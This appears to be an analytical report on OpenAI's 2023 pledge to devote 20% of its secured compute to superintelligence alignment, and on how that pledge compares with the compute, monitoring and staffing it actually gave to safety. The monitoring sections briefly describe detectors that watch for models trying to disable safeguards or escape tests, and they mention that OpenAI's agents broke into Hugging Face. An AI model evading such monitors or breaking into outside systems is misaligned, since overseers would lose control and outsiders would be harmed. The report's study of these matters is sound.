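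OpenAI also described the recipient of the compute in two ways. At the top of the post, it promised the compute to "this effort", right after mentioning the new team. Further down, it promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Nobody seems to have paid much attention to the difference in 2023, but it became the main point of dispute a year later.

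### What the promise amounts to as compute grows

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year, and the company's total compute triples every year. The growth rate is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate for OpenAI. The company would then use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over the four years. The percentages below are shares of the company's compute in each year.

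| Year of the pledge | Company's compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% (80 units) | 0.5% (20 units) | 0.5% (20 units) |

So OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still spend only 2% of its compute on superintelligence alignment, or even 0.5%. It would use the smallest share of its compute by leaving most of the work to the end. The 17 units in the last column would have taken up a sixth of the company's compute in the first year, but in the fourth year OpenAI could provide them by devoting all its chips to the work for a little over two days.

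Readers who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute over the four years would have expected 800 units. That is ten times the four-year total at 20 units a year, and 40 times the total at five units a year.

If growth were slower, the pledge would be a larger share of OpenAI's total compute. If compute only doubled each year, the company would use 1,500 units in total, and 20 units a year would be 5.3% of them. With no growth, the share would stay at 20%. Leike's definition of "secured" also raises the share. If OpenAI had as much compute on order in July 2023 as it had running, the base would be 200 units and the pledge 40 a year, or 4% of the 4,000. But the company could hardly have handed over 40 of its 100 working units while it waited for the rest to arrive, so a slow start would have been reasonable under this definition.

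Some people noticed the problem at once. Wiblin asked Leike a question from a listener who suspected that OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the new compute was far more than a threefold increase. This is a good answer for research that needs the same amount of compute however many chips the rest of the company has. It is less convincing for research on the largest models, which needs more compute as the models grow. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20% as it acquired more compute. Leike didn't promise that, but he expected that the team could get more if it had a good way to use it.

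### The complaints of May 2024

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI closed the team. He wrote on X that the team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). His complaint included no figure, so it can't show how far short of compute the team was. It is still important evidence, because he made it under his own name and had been the pledge's main public advocate. Altman replied that he appreciated Leike's work and that OpenAI was committed to safety.

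Four days later, Kahn published accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals and that Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

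The refusals matter more than the size of the budget. A small budget in the first few months might have meant only that the research was at an early stage. In 2023 Leike told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely, and he told Wiblin that none of its methods was really ready to run at scale. But a team with more compute than it can use doesn't keep asking for extra. Leike also told Wiblin that "we've mostly won" if all the team had to do was ask for more chips, because he was confident that OpenAI would listen to a good case for more compute.

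Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return. No one else on the team had enough influence to win an argument over compute. A sixth source said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account implies that internal politics caused much of the shortage, while the second implies that OpenAI probably never put the pledge into its budget. Both could be true, since a team that was short of compute in September could have been even shorter in January.

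The team evidently had enough compute for some research, since in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

All six sources were anonymous. The team had about 25 members when it closed, so six would be almost a quarter of it, although some may have worked elsewhere in the company. They may also have heard the same figures from the same colleague, and any who were on the team had reason to resent its closure. On the other hand, they risked losing their jobs or shares by talking, and they described a specific budgeting process and named executives. OpenAI could have refuted a false account by publishing the team's budget.

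### The New Yorker's figure of 1–2%

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more precise figure in a New Yorker profile of Altman. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. thezvi's newsletter post about the profile, *OpenAI #16*, quotes the passage at length. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars.

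One researcher told them that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1–2% is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower. For example, a team with 2% of the chips, each a third as fast as the others, would have about 0.7% of the computing power.

The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Even if they were right about the chips, profit may not have been the reason, because training a leading model takes a very large number of fast chips working together, while many research experiments run well enough on older ones. OpenAI's denial, as The New Yorker reported it, concerns why the team got the chips it did, not how much compute it had.

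It is also unclear whether "the company's compute" includes the chips used to answer ChatGPT users' questions. If it does, and research used about three quarters of the total, as in the 2024 estimates Gan cites, the team had roughly 1.3–2.7% of the research compute.

Even that is low for a team of this size. Its 25 members were about 3% of the roughly 770 people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, most of whom did not do research. By The New Yorker's figures, the team had less compute per person than the company as a whole, although Wiblin had suggested in 2023 that it might have about the most of any team.

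According to the profile, Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The conversation was presumably private, and the most likely source is Leike or someone he confided in, so the account is weaker evidence than a document. Murati's reported remark also contradicts Leike, who publicly defended 20% in 2023 as a realistic amount for OpenAI to provide.

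He also told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who worried about superintelligence had a reason to join or stay at OpenAI if the company was going to spend a fifth of its compute on the problem. The promise would have had that effect whether or not OpenAI kept it. For thezvi, this is the worst part of the story, because people made career decisions based on an offer that the company later called unrealistic.

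The newsletter heads the passage "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which the evidence doesn't quite support. Leike spoke in 2023 as if he fully expected the compute to arrive, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, had made the project his main research focus. More likely, OpenAI announced a number without first working out which other projects would lose chips. The managers of those projects would then have had good reason to refuse when the team asked for its share.

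### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not.

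The senators' wording was unfortunate because OpenAI had to give a percentage only if it admitted that it would not keep the promise. They also left out the words "secured to date", so they were asking about a much larger commitment than the one OpenAI had made.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would uphold the commitment, as NDTV (2024) reported. He described it as a promise that "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" would go to AI safety over several years. He wrote that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. Altman repeated on X the next day that it applied "across the entire company". Kwon did not state in his answer how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

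His description differs from the original promise in several ways:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Letter to senators, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Period | The next four years | "A multi-year period" |

"At least" makes the promise slightly stronger, but the other two changes make it much weaker. A period of several years sets no deadline, and AI safety can include much work unrelated to superintelligence.

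Kwon kept the limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured", so his answer was more accurate than the senators' question. But a reader who didn't already know about the limit could easily have missed it. NDTV summarised the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

### One team or all safety work

Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised the compute to a single team. Leike had told Wiblin a year earlier that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". He explained that his team might develop a method and that another team, good at running things at large scale, might then use most of the compute. He told Filan that the compute was for "this effort", then corrected himself to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". Leike's account is the best available evidence of what OpenAI meant, because he gave it before there was any dispute and,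 as the team's co-leader, had every reason to claim all of the compute for his team.

But it does not support the rest of Kwon's answer. In 2023 OpenAI described the team's research as "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. The promise therefore used something close to the narrow definition of safety, while Kwon's letter used the broad one.

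The broad definition could make the promise very easy to keep. Leike told Filan that the old alignment team's work on current models had become a large project across many other teams, probably involving more than a hundred people. Much of it was training from human feedback. If OpenAI counted all the compute for that training and for the filters that check users' messages, it might reach 20% of its July 2023 compute without running any additional experiments on superintelligence.

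The most natural reading is that OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. Other teams' work on the problem would then count toward the promise, but the Superalignment team probably used most of the compute that counted before May 2024. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and no one has identified another team that was using large amounts of compute on the same problem in 2023 or early 2024. The teams that were supposed to run successful methods on a large scale had to wait for researchers to develop them.

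### Comparing 1–2% with 20%

The New Yorker's figure and the promise have different denominators, although people often compare them. Farrow and Marantz's sources said the team got 1–2% of the company's compute, presumably at the time they were working with the team. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had tripled between those dates, the promised amount would be about 6.7% of the new total, and the team's share would fall short by a factor of three to seven instead of 10 to 20.

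The next table converts the 1–2% into units, again setting the compute secured by July 2023 at 100 units a year, and compares the result with two possible schedules.

| Company's compute | The team's 1–2% in units | Share of a promised 20 units a year | Share of a promised 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (100) | 1–2 | 5–10% | 20–40% |
| Doubled (200) | 2–4 | 10–20% | 40–80% |
| Tripled (300) | 3–6 | 15–30% | 60–120% |

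If OpenAI meant 20 units a year, the team received far less than its share in every row. For 1–2% of OpenAI's compute to equal 20 of the original units, that compute would have had to grow 10 to 20 times in the ten months before the team closed. If OpenAI meant five units a year and its compute had tripled, the team might have received roughly what it was promised. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI would have been on schedule even without any growth in its compute.

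The New Yorker's figure alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources are more useful because they compared the team's compute with the right total, which is what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company's later growth can't explain why they put the team's share below 20%, but a schedule of five units a year still could.

But the executives don't seem to have had such a schedule in mind. Five units a year would have been at most 5% of OpenAI's compute, and a smaller share each year. Murati would have had little reason to call that unrealistic. If The New Yorker reported the conversation accurately, she understood the promise to be demanding and thought the company had no way to keep it. OpenAI could also have ended the complaints at any time by telling the team when its compute would arrive, but according to Kahn's source it never did.

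It is reasonably well established that the team at the centre of the promise got far less compute than 20% of the July 2023 total each year, that managers refused its requests for more, and that OpenAI gave it no schedule. The first two points rest on several anonymous accounts from two separate investigations, and Leike's public complaint is consistent with both points. None of this shows that OpenAI has broken the promise as written, because it has until July 2027 to provide the rest.

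Even in July 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise unless it publishes how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that went to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI's 2026 figure of 20% for monitoring overhead can't be used instead, because it is a percentage of the compute used by the work being monitored.

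## Total compute, monitoring costs and later commitments

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its compute goes to safety, though its total compute is much better documented. The company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024 and perhaps $17 billion in 2025, and it expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Outsiders have estimated how much of this went to research, but not how much of the research was on safety. In August 2026 OpenAI put the compute used to monitor its models at about 20% of the compute used for the work it monitors, rather than of its total compute.

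### Total and research compute

The most detailed breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is for 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The breakdown lists $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only one year's portion, because OpenAI had spread its research compute costs over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so estimated research compute at $2 billion for 2024.

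On that assumption, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, of which $5 billion, or 74%, was for research and development (R&D). If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, R&D compute would have been $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and Epoch thinks they leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch still considers the totals about right, because a company with $3.7 billion in revenue and large losses must have spent well over $4 billion.

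Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) leads to a similar figure. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion, and R&D took around half of that. The two estimates may rest on some of the same reporting, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

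Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave the $50 billion figure in sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Year | All compute | R&D compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $30 million | no figure | Brockman's testimony |
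| 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about $5 billion | Epoch AI, from investor documents |
| 2025 | about $17 billion | $8–9 billion | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | no figure | Brockman's testimony; Epoch AI |

OpenAI's computing power has grown even faster than its spending on compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, rose from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. A safety programme that had a fifth of the chips at the end of 2023 and received no more would have had 1.2% of the company's computing power two years later.

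### Why none of the estimates includes safety

Company accounts usually group costs by function, so a safety experiment and an attempt to make the next model better at coding would both fall under R&D. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025 and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The R&D figure is more than twice Epoch's estimate of R&D compute spending for the year, presumably because it also includes researchers' pay.

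Outsiders can estimate the cost of a large training run because it leaves physical evidence. Epoch AI estimated the cost for GPT-4.5 from a likely cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona), a likely duration (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. Nobody could produce even such a wide range for safety research, which has no data centre of its own and often doesn't result in a product. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training of released models. Most safety research would be part of that research and experiments category.

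OpenAI itself might find it hard to separate safety compute from the rest. In August 2026 it described applying its alignment methods at more stages of training for its most capable models, for instance by changing the rewards to discourage unsafe behaviour. If the same training run makes a model better at programming and more honest about its mistakes, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the compute to count as safety.

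Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that developers could publish. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its own AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If OpenAI had given safety the same share of its research compute in 2025, when research used about half of its total compute, safety would have received about 3% of the total. There is no evidence of whether OpenAI gave safety that share or less.

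### What the percentages would have cost

The next table converts several possible safety shares into dollars, using $5 billion of R&D compute for 2024 and $9 billion for 2025.

| Share of R&D compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $90 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $180 million |
| 6% | $300 million | $540 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| One third | $1.7 billion | $3 billion |

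The New Yorker's sources said that the Superalignment team got 1–2% of the company's compute. At the 2024 rate of spending, that is $68–136 million a year, or roughly $3–5 million for each of its 25 or so members. Few university groups could afford that much compute. It may still have been too little for experiments on the largest models, since one training run for GPT-4.5 could have cost more than the team's compute for a year.

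OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July of that year, so the 20% row doesn't show what the pledge would cost. Renting a fifth of the chips that Epoch thinks OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, at $2 an hour each, would have cost about $360 million a year, or $1.4 billion over four years. This is consistent with The New Yorker's estimate that the pledge was worth more than a billion dollars.

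### The monitoring overhead

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring more of its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. The most serious cases go to staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though it varied a lot between jobs.

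Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, correctly explained that the 20% applied to the work the system covered. Anyone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that a fifth of OpenAI's compute now went to safety, especially because the company had promised 20% three years earlier.

Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 of them. Monitoring adds 20% of 30, or 6 units. The company then uses 106 units, and monitoring is 6 ÷ 106, or about 5.7% of the new total. The result depends almost entirely on how much work the system covers:

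| Units monitored, out of 100 | Units added | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 6 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 16.7% |

So even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring's share of compute would be 16.7%, because the monitoring adds to the total. These figures also assume that OpenAI can get extra chips. If it can't, monitoring displaces other work, and its share is slightly lower. For example, if 30 of the company's 100 units were divided between monitored work and its monitoring, 25 would go to the work and 5 to the monitoring, which is 5% of the total.

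OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute the monitoring system covers. In August it required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for evaluations, if they involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August it also monitored every use of tools by Astra, a more capable model that it had not yet released. These rules would not have covered older models' answers to ChatGPT users. The 20% also applies only to inference. Reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before training can reward it, but it also uses compute to update the model. If inference made up 60% of a training run's compute, monitoring would add 12% to the total.

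Monitoring will probably cover more as OpenAI replaces older models with ones above the threshold, which could make it very expensive. If it covered only a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, it would cost $1 billion a year at the August rate, equal to 20% of all R&D compute in 2024. Constantin says OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

### The training pause

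OpenAI announced in the same post that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it tightened security and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and many of those jobs had not yet restarted.

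According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. Fortune reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI was therefore at least partly keeping an earlier promise, and accepted some loss to do so.

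The size of that cost is unclear. If the paused training normally used a tenth of the compute in OpenAI's 2026 budget, two weeks of that compute would be worth about $190 million. But OpenAI could have used the chips for something else during the pause, so its main loss was probably the delay to its next models.

### Whether monitoring and pauses count

Monitoring clearly counts as safety under the broad definition, and much of it also fits the narrow one. A system that watches for a model trying to disable its safeguards or break out of a test is meant to keep highly capable AI under control, so it is closer to AGI safety than the borderline cases of content moderation and ordinary product testing.

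Monitoring is a running cost, however, and grows automatically with the work it covers. A company that doubles its most dangerous training will also roughly double its monitoring bill, and its safety share may rise even though it has learned nothing new about alignment. Monitoring also protects OpenAI's own computers and helps it avoid another public break-in, so even a company with little interest in the long-term future would want some of it. I'd count monitoring as a real safety expense but list it separately from alignment research.

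Pausing other research can raise safety's measured share of compute without adding any safety compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of research compute, including 6 on safety, and pauses half of the other 94. Safety's share of the research still running rises from 6% to 11%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure systems before other research.

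The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, though, than a small rise in the safety share would be. Delay puts a company with strong competitors at a disadvantage, and OpenAI could not make up the lost time by relabelling anything. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this evidence somewhat, because it put OpenAI under pressure to respond whatever its priorities were.

### Promises and demands since 2023

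OpenAI has made several international and national commitments since its 2023 pledge, but none is known to specify an amount of money, staff or compute for safety.

| Promise or demand | Year | Resources for safety | Amount specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by then | Yes |
| Proposal by Bengio and colleagues | 2023 | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | Yes |
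| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | "Sufficient resources" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Appropriate staff, money and compute | No |
| White House Accord | 2026 | Internal safety teams by 31 December | Only a date |

OpenAI and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the severe risks of their models, set limits on acceptable risk, and assign "sufficient resources" to this work, but each company decides what is sufficient. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team that same month, and nothing in the wording of the commitments would have prevented the closure. OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "remains committed" to its promises from Seoul and an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England.

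The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the kinds of resources and explicitly includes compute. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security, as OpenAI did, agree that their management will oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for the most serious risks. The only important number for compute in the EU rules is the threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, which is more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets such legal duties, uses thresholds of this kind to decide which models it covers. These thresholds determine when a company must manage risks, but not how much it must spend on doing so.

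Six companies, including OpenAI, made the newest commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI already has safety teams, so the December deadline need not change its staffing. A company without one could presumably comply by appointing five people, unless the January standards set a minimum size.

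Bengio and colleagues proposed a minimum of a third, which would be far more demanding. A third of OpenAI's $19 billion R&D budget for 2025 would have been $6.3 billion, slightly more than it spent on sales and marketing. Even if each of the 200 or so safety staff in Kolter's testimony cost $2 million a year, they would cost $400 million in total, or about 2% of that budget. To reach a third, OpenAI would have had to hire thousands of people or give safety research several billion dollars' worth of compute.

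### A fixed minimum and the problem of relabelling

A guaranteed minimum share of compute would spare safety research from competing for chips every few months, a protection the Superalignment team lacked. Safety researchers would still have to justify individual experiments, but managers of a delayed product could not take their chips. A share of current compute would also grow with the company, unlike the 2023 pledge.

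Competition is another reason for a minimum that applies to everyone. A company that alone diverts a fifth of its research compute may fall behind its rivals. According to Constantin, when OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same. A common minimum would reduce the disadvantage of acting cautiously, and outsiders could enforce a number more easily than a word like "sufficient".

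The right number is hard to choose. A third may be too much for a field with few experiments ready to run at large scale, and too little if a company is about to train something it can't control. Returns may also diminish sharply, as in Gan's model. But these concerns are about how high to set the minimum, and a modest one would avoid most of them.

Relabelling is a more serious problem. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for alignment experiments, 4 for testing dangerous abilities, 10 for monitoring and 15 for training its chatbot on human feedback. Its safety share might be 10% or less under a narrow definition but 35% under a broad one, which is enough to meet Bengio and colleagues' target without reallocating any compute. The company wouldn't have to lie, since reasonable people disagree about whether training on human feedback counts as safety work. It could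 also meet the target with wasteful work, such as repeating old safety experiments on chips that nobody else wants.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow AI development by moving compute away from capability research, and describes how to check that they have done so. In its example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Each company would log every job, with its type, the model and user involved, the kind of chip and the hours used. Auditors could then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, so that a cluster of old chips would not look as valuable as a cluster of new ones. The example log lists monitoring in its own category, separate from R&D.

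Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's compute, that is accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to enforce a small minimum for safety. Anthropic's estimated safety share was 6% of its research compute, so with an error of that size, an auditor could miss such a share entirely or report one where none existed.

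The definition and the auditors are therefore at least as important as the percentage. A regulator could require a minimum for a short list of activities under the narrow definition, count monitoring separately, and have someone outside the company classify doubtful cases. Four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are already taking part in a pilot to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic plans to go further and have outside evaluators track measures such as its compute allocation. OpenAI could ask its assessors to do the same, starting with how much of its compute the new monitoring covers.

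## Safety staff and safety ratings at other developers

The only count that covers several AI developers shows OpenAI with slightly more safety staff than Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI combined, and a larger share of its staff in safety than the three combined. A narrower estimate of research staff nearly reverses that order. Safety ratings don't resolve the disagreement because they hardly measure staff, money or compute.

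### Olson's count

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in Bloomberg Opinion on 18 March 2026, Parmy Olson gives "a rough estimate" of the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI. Olson likens the investment in safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money spent on making models more powerful. According to Mentat, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, so Anthropic and DeepMind had about 170 between them.

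If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, as the press reported, its 200 or so safety staff were 4.4% of the company. That leaves about 173 safety staff among at least 6,500 people at the other three companies, or 2.7% at most. OpenAI's lead would disappear only if it had about 5,900 employees, because 200 people would then be 3.4% of its staff too.

This is surprising given Anthropic's reputation as the safety company, but Anthropic may still have had a high share of safety staff, because the figure combines it with DeepMind. Olson had put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,000 in a column the month before. If Anthropic and DeepMind split the 170 evenly, Anthropic's share was 4.3%, about the same as OpenAI's. If DeepMind had only 30, Anthropic's share was 7%. OpenAI would have had the most safety staff in either case, but Anthropic would have had by far the largest share in the second.

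The definition of a safety job could matter even more. Mentat objects that the count doesn't define one, although alignment research, policy work and policing abusive accounts are quite different jobs. If Olson's 200 is the same broad figure as Kolter's, and the numbers for the other companies cover only research teams, the comparison overstates OpenAI's safety staff relative to theirs.

### A narrower estimate from 2025

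A September 2025 estimate of the size of the whole AI safety field ranks the companies quite differently. It lists 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, and does not include xAI. It puts the field's total at about 620 technical FTEs across 68 organisations, so these four companies employed about 15% of them.

For the companies, the estimate's author judged headcount from research agendas and published work, counting only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. One reader was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were. The author agreed that they could be too low, because both companies were growing quickly and might have many employees who worked on safety only some of the time.

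Estimating a team's size from its publications also undercounts safety researchers at companies that restrict publishing, and former OpenAI employees have complained about limits on what they could publish. The figure of 15 looks too low for OpenAI. The company listed seven safety research teams and projects in a survey that autumn, which would leave about two people for each. Some of the seven may have shared staff, but probably not enough for 15 people to cover them all.

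The counts of 15 and 200 for OpenAI are only eight months apart, so growth can't explain much of the difference. Most of the 200 probably do work that the estimate left out. If all of them were technical safety researchers by the estimate's definition, OpenAI alone would have had nearly a third as many as the entire field had in 2025.

A second list, of governance and policy staff, has ten FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind. DeepMind was originally the only frontier developer on it. When a reader asked why, the author promised to add more, but Anthropic and xAI are still missing. Adding the two lists would therefore give DeepMind and Anthropic 40 each, although Anthropic certainly has policy staff. The technical list also has errors, such as two entries for the same research group, one with 10 people and one with 40. The estimates for the companies are best treated as rough minimums.

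### What the companies answer when asked

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers. Since 2025, the institute has used its survey for the Index to ask each company to name its technical safety teams, distinguish work on current products from forward-looking research, and give the approximate number of FTEs, counting each person once. Full answers would let outsiders calculate figures under both the broad and the narrow definition, at least for technical staff.

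| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subjects, no number | Seven teams and projects, no number | Eight teams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Question left blank | Question left blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 | Question left blank | No survey |
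| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Declined as confidential | 20–30 | At least 10 |

xAI is the only American company that has given a number. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that three engineers worked on a mixture of long-term research and safeguards, and that one more person worked on product safety. Olson's two or three is consistent with a team that stayed tiny or lost someone.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported 20–30 safety staff in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and "10+" in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The apparent cut of half or more may only reflect a change in which teams it described. The 2025 figure covered teams for evaluation, safety and post-training, the last stages of preparing a model. The 2026 figure covered a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. None of those people would clearly count under the narrow definition.

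OpenAI's answers list subjects such as interpretability, oversight and control, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The company could evidently have given a number too, because Kolter gave one in court three weeks before the Index stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI may have thought a figure for technical FTEs alone would look small beside 200. It may also have wanted to keep information about its teams from competitors, as Zhipu did in 2025.

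### The counts side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that is not comparable with the first row, usually because the definition is narrower or unknown.

| Company | Safety staff | All staff | Share | Date | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | about 4,500 | 4.4% | March–May 2026 | Broad | Kolter's testimony; press reports |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI | about 373* | more than 11,000 | 3.4%* | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, otherwise unclear | Olson, from Mentat |
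| Anthropic and DeepMind | about 170* | no figure | – | March 2026 | As above | Subtraction from Olson's total |
| xAI | 2 or 3* | no figure | – | March 2026 | As above | Mentat |
| OpenAI | 15* | about 3,000 | 0.5%* | September 2025 | Full-time technical safety | Estimate of the field |
| Anthropic | 40* | about 2,000 (February 2026) | 2%* | September 2025 | As above | Estimate of the field; Olson |
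| Google DeepMind | 30* | no figure | – | September 2025 | As above | Estimate of the field |
| Meta | 5* | no figure | – | September 2025 | As above | Estimate of the field |
| xAI | 4* | no figure | – | July 2025 | Technical staff, including product safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | at least 10* | no figure | – | July 2026 | Product safety only | Future of Life Institute |

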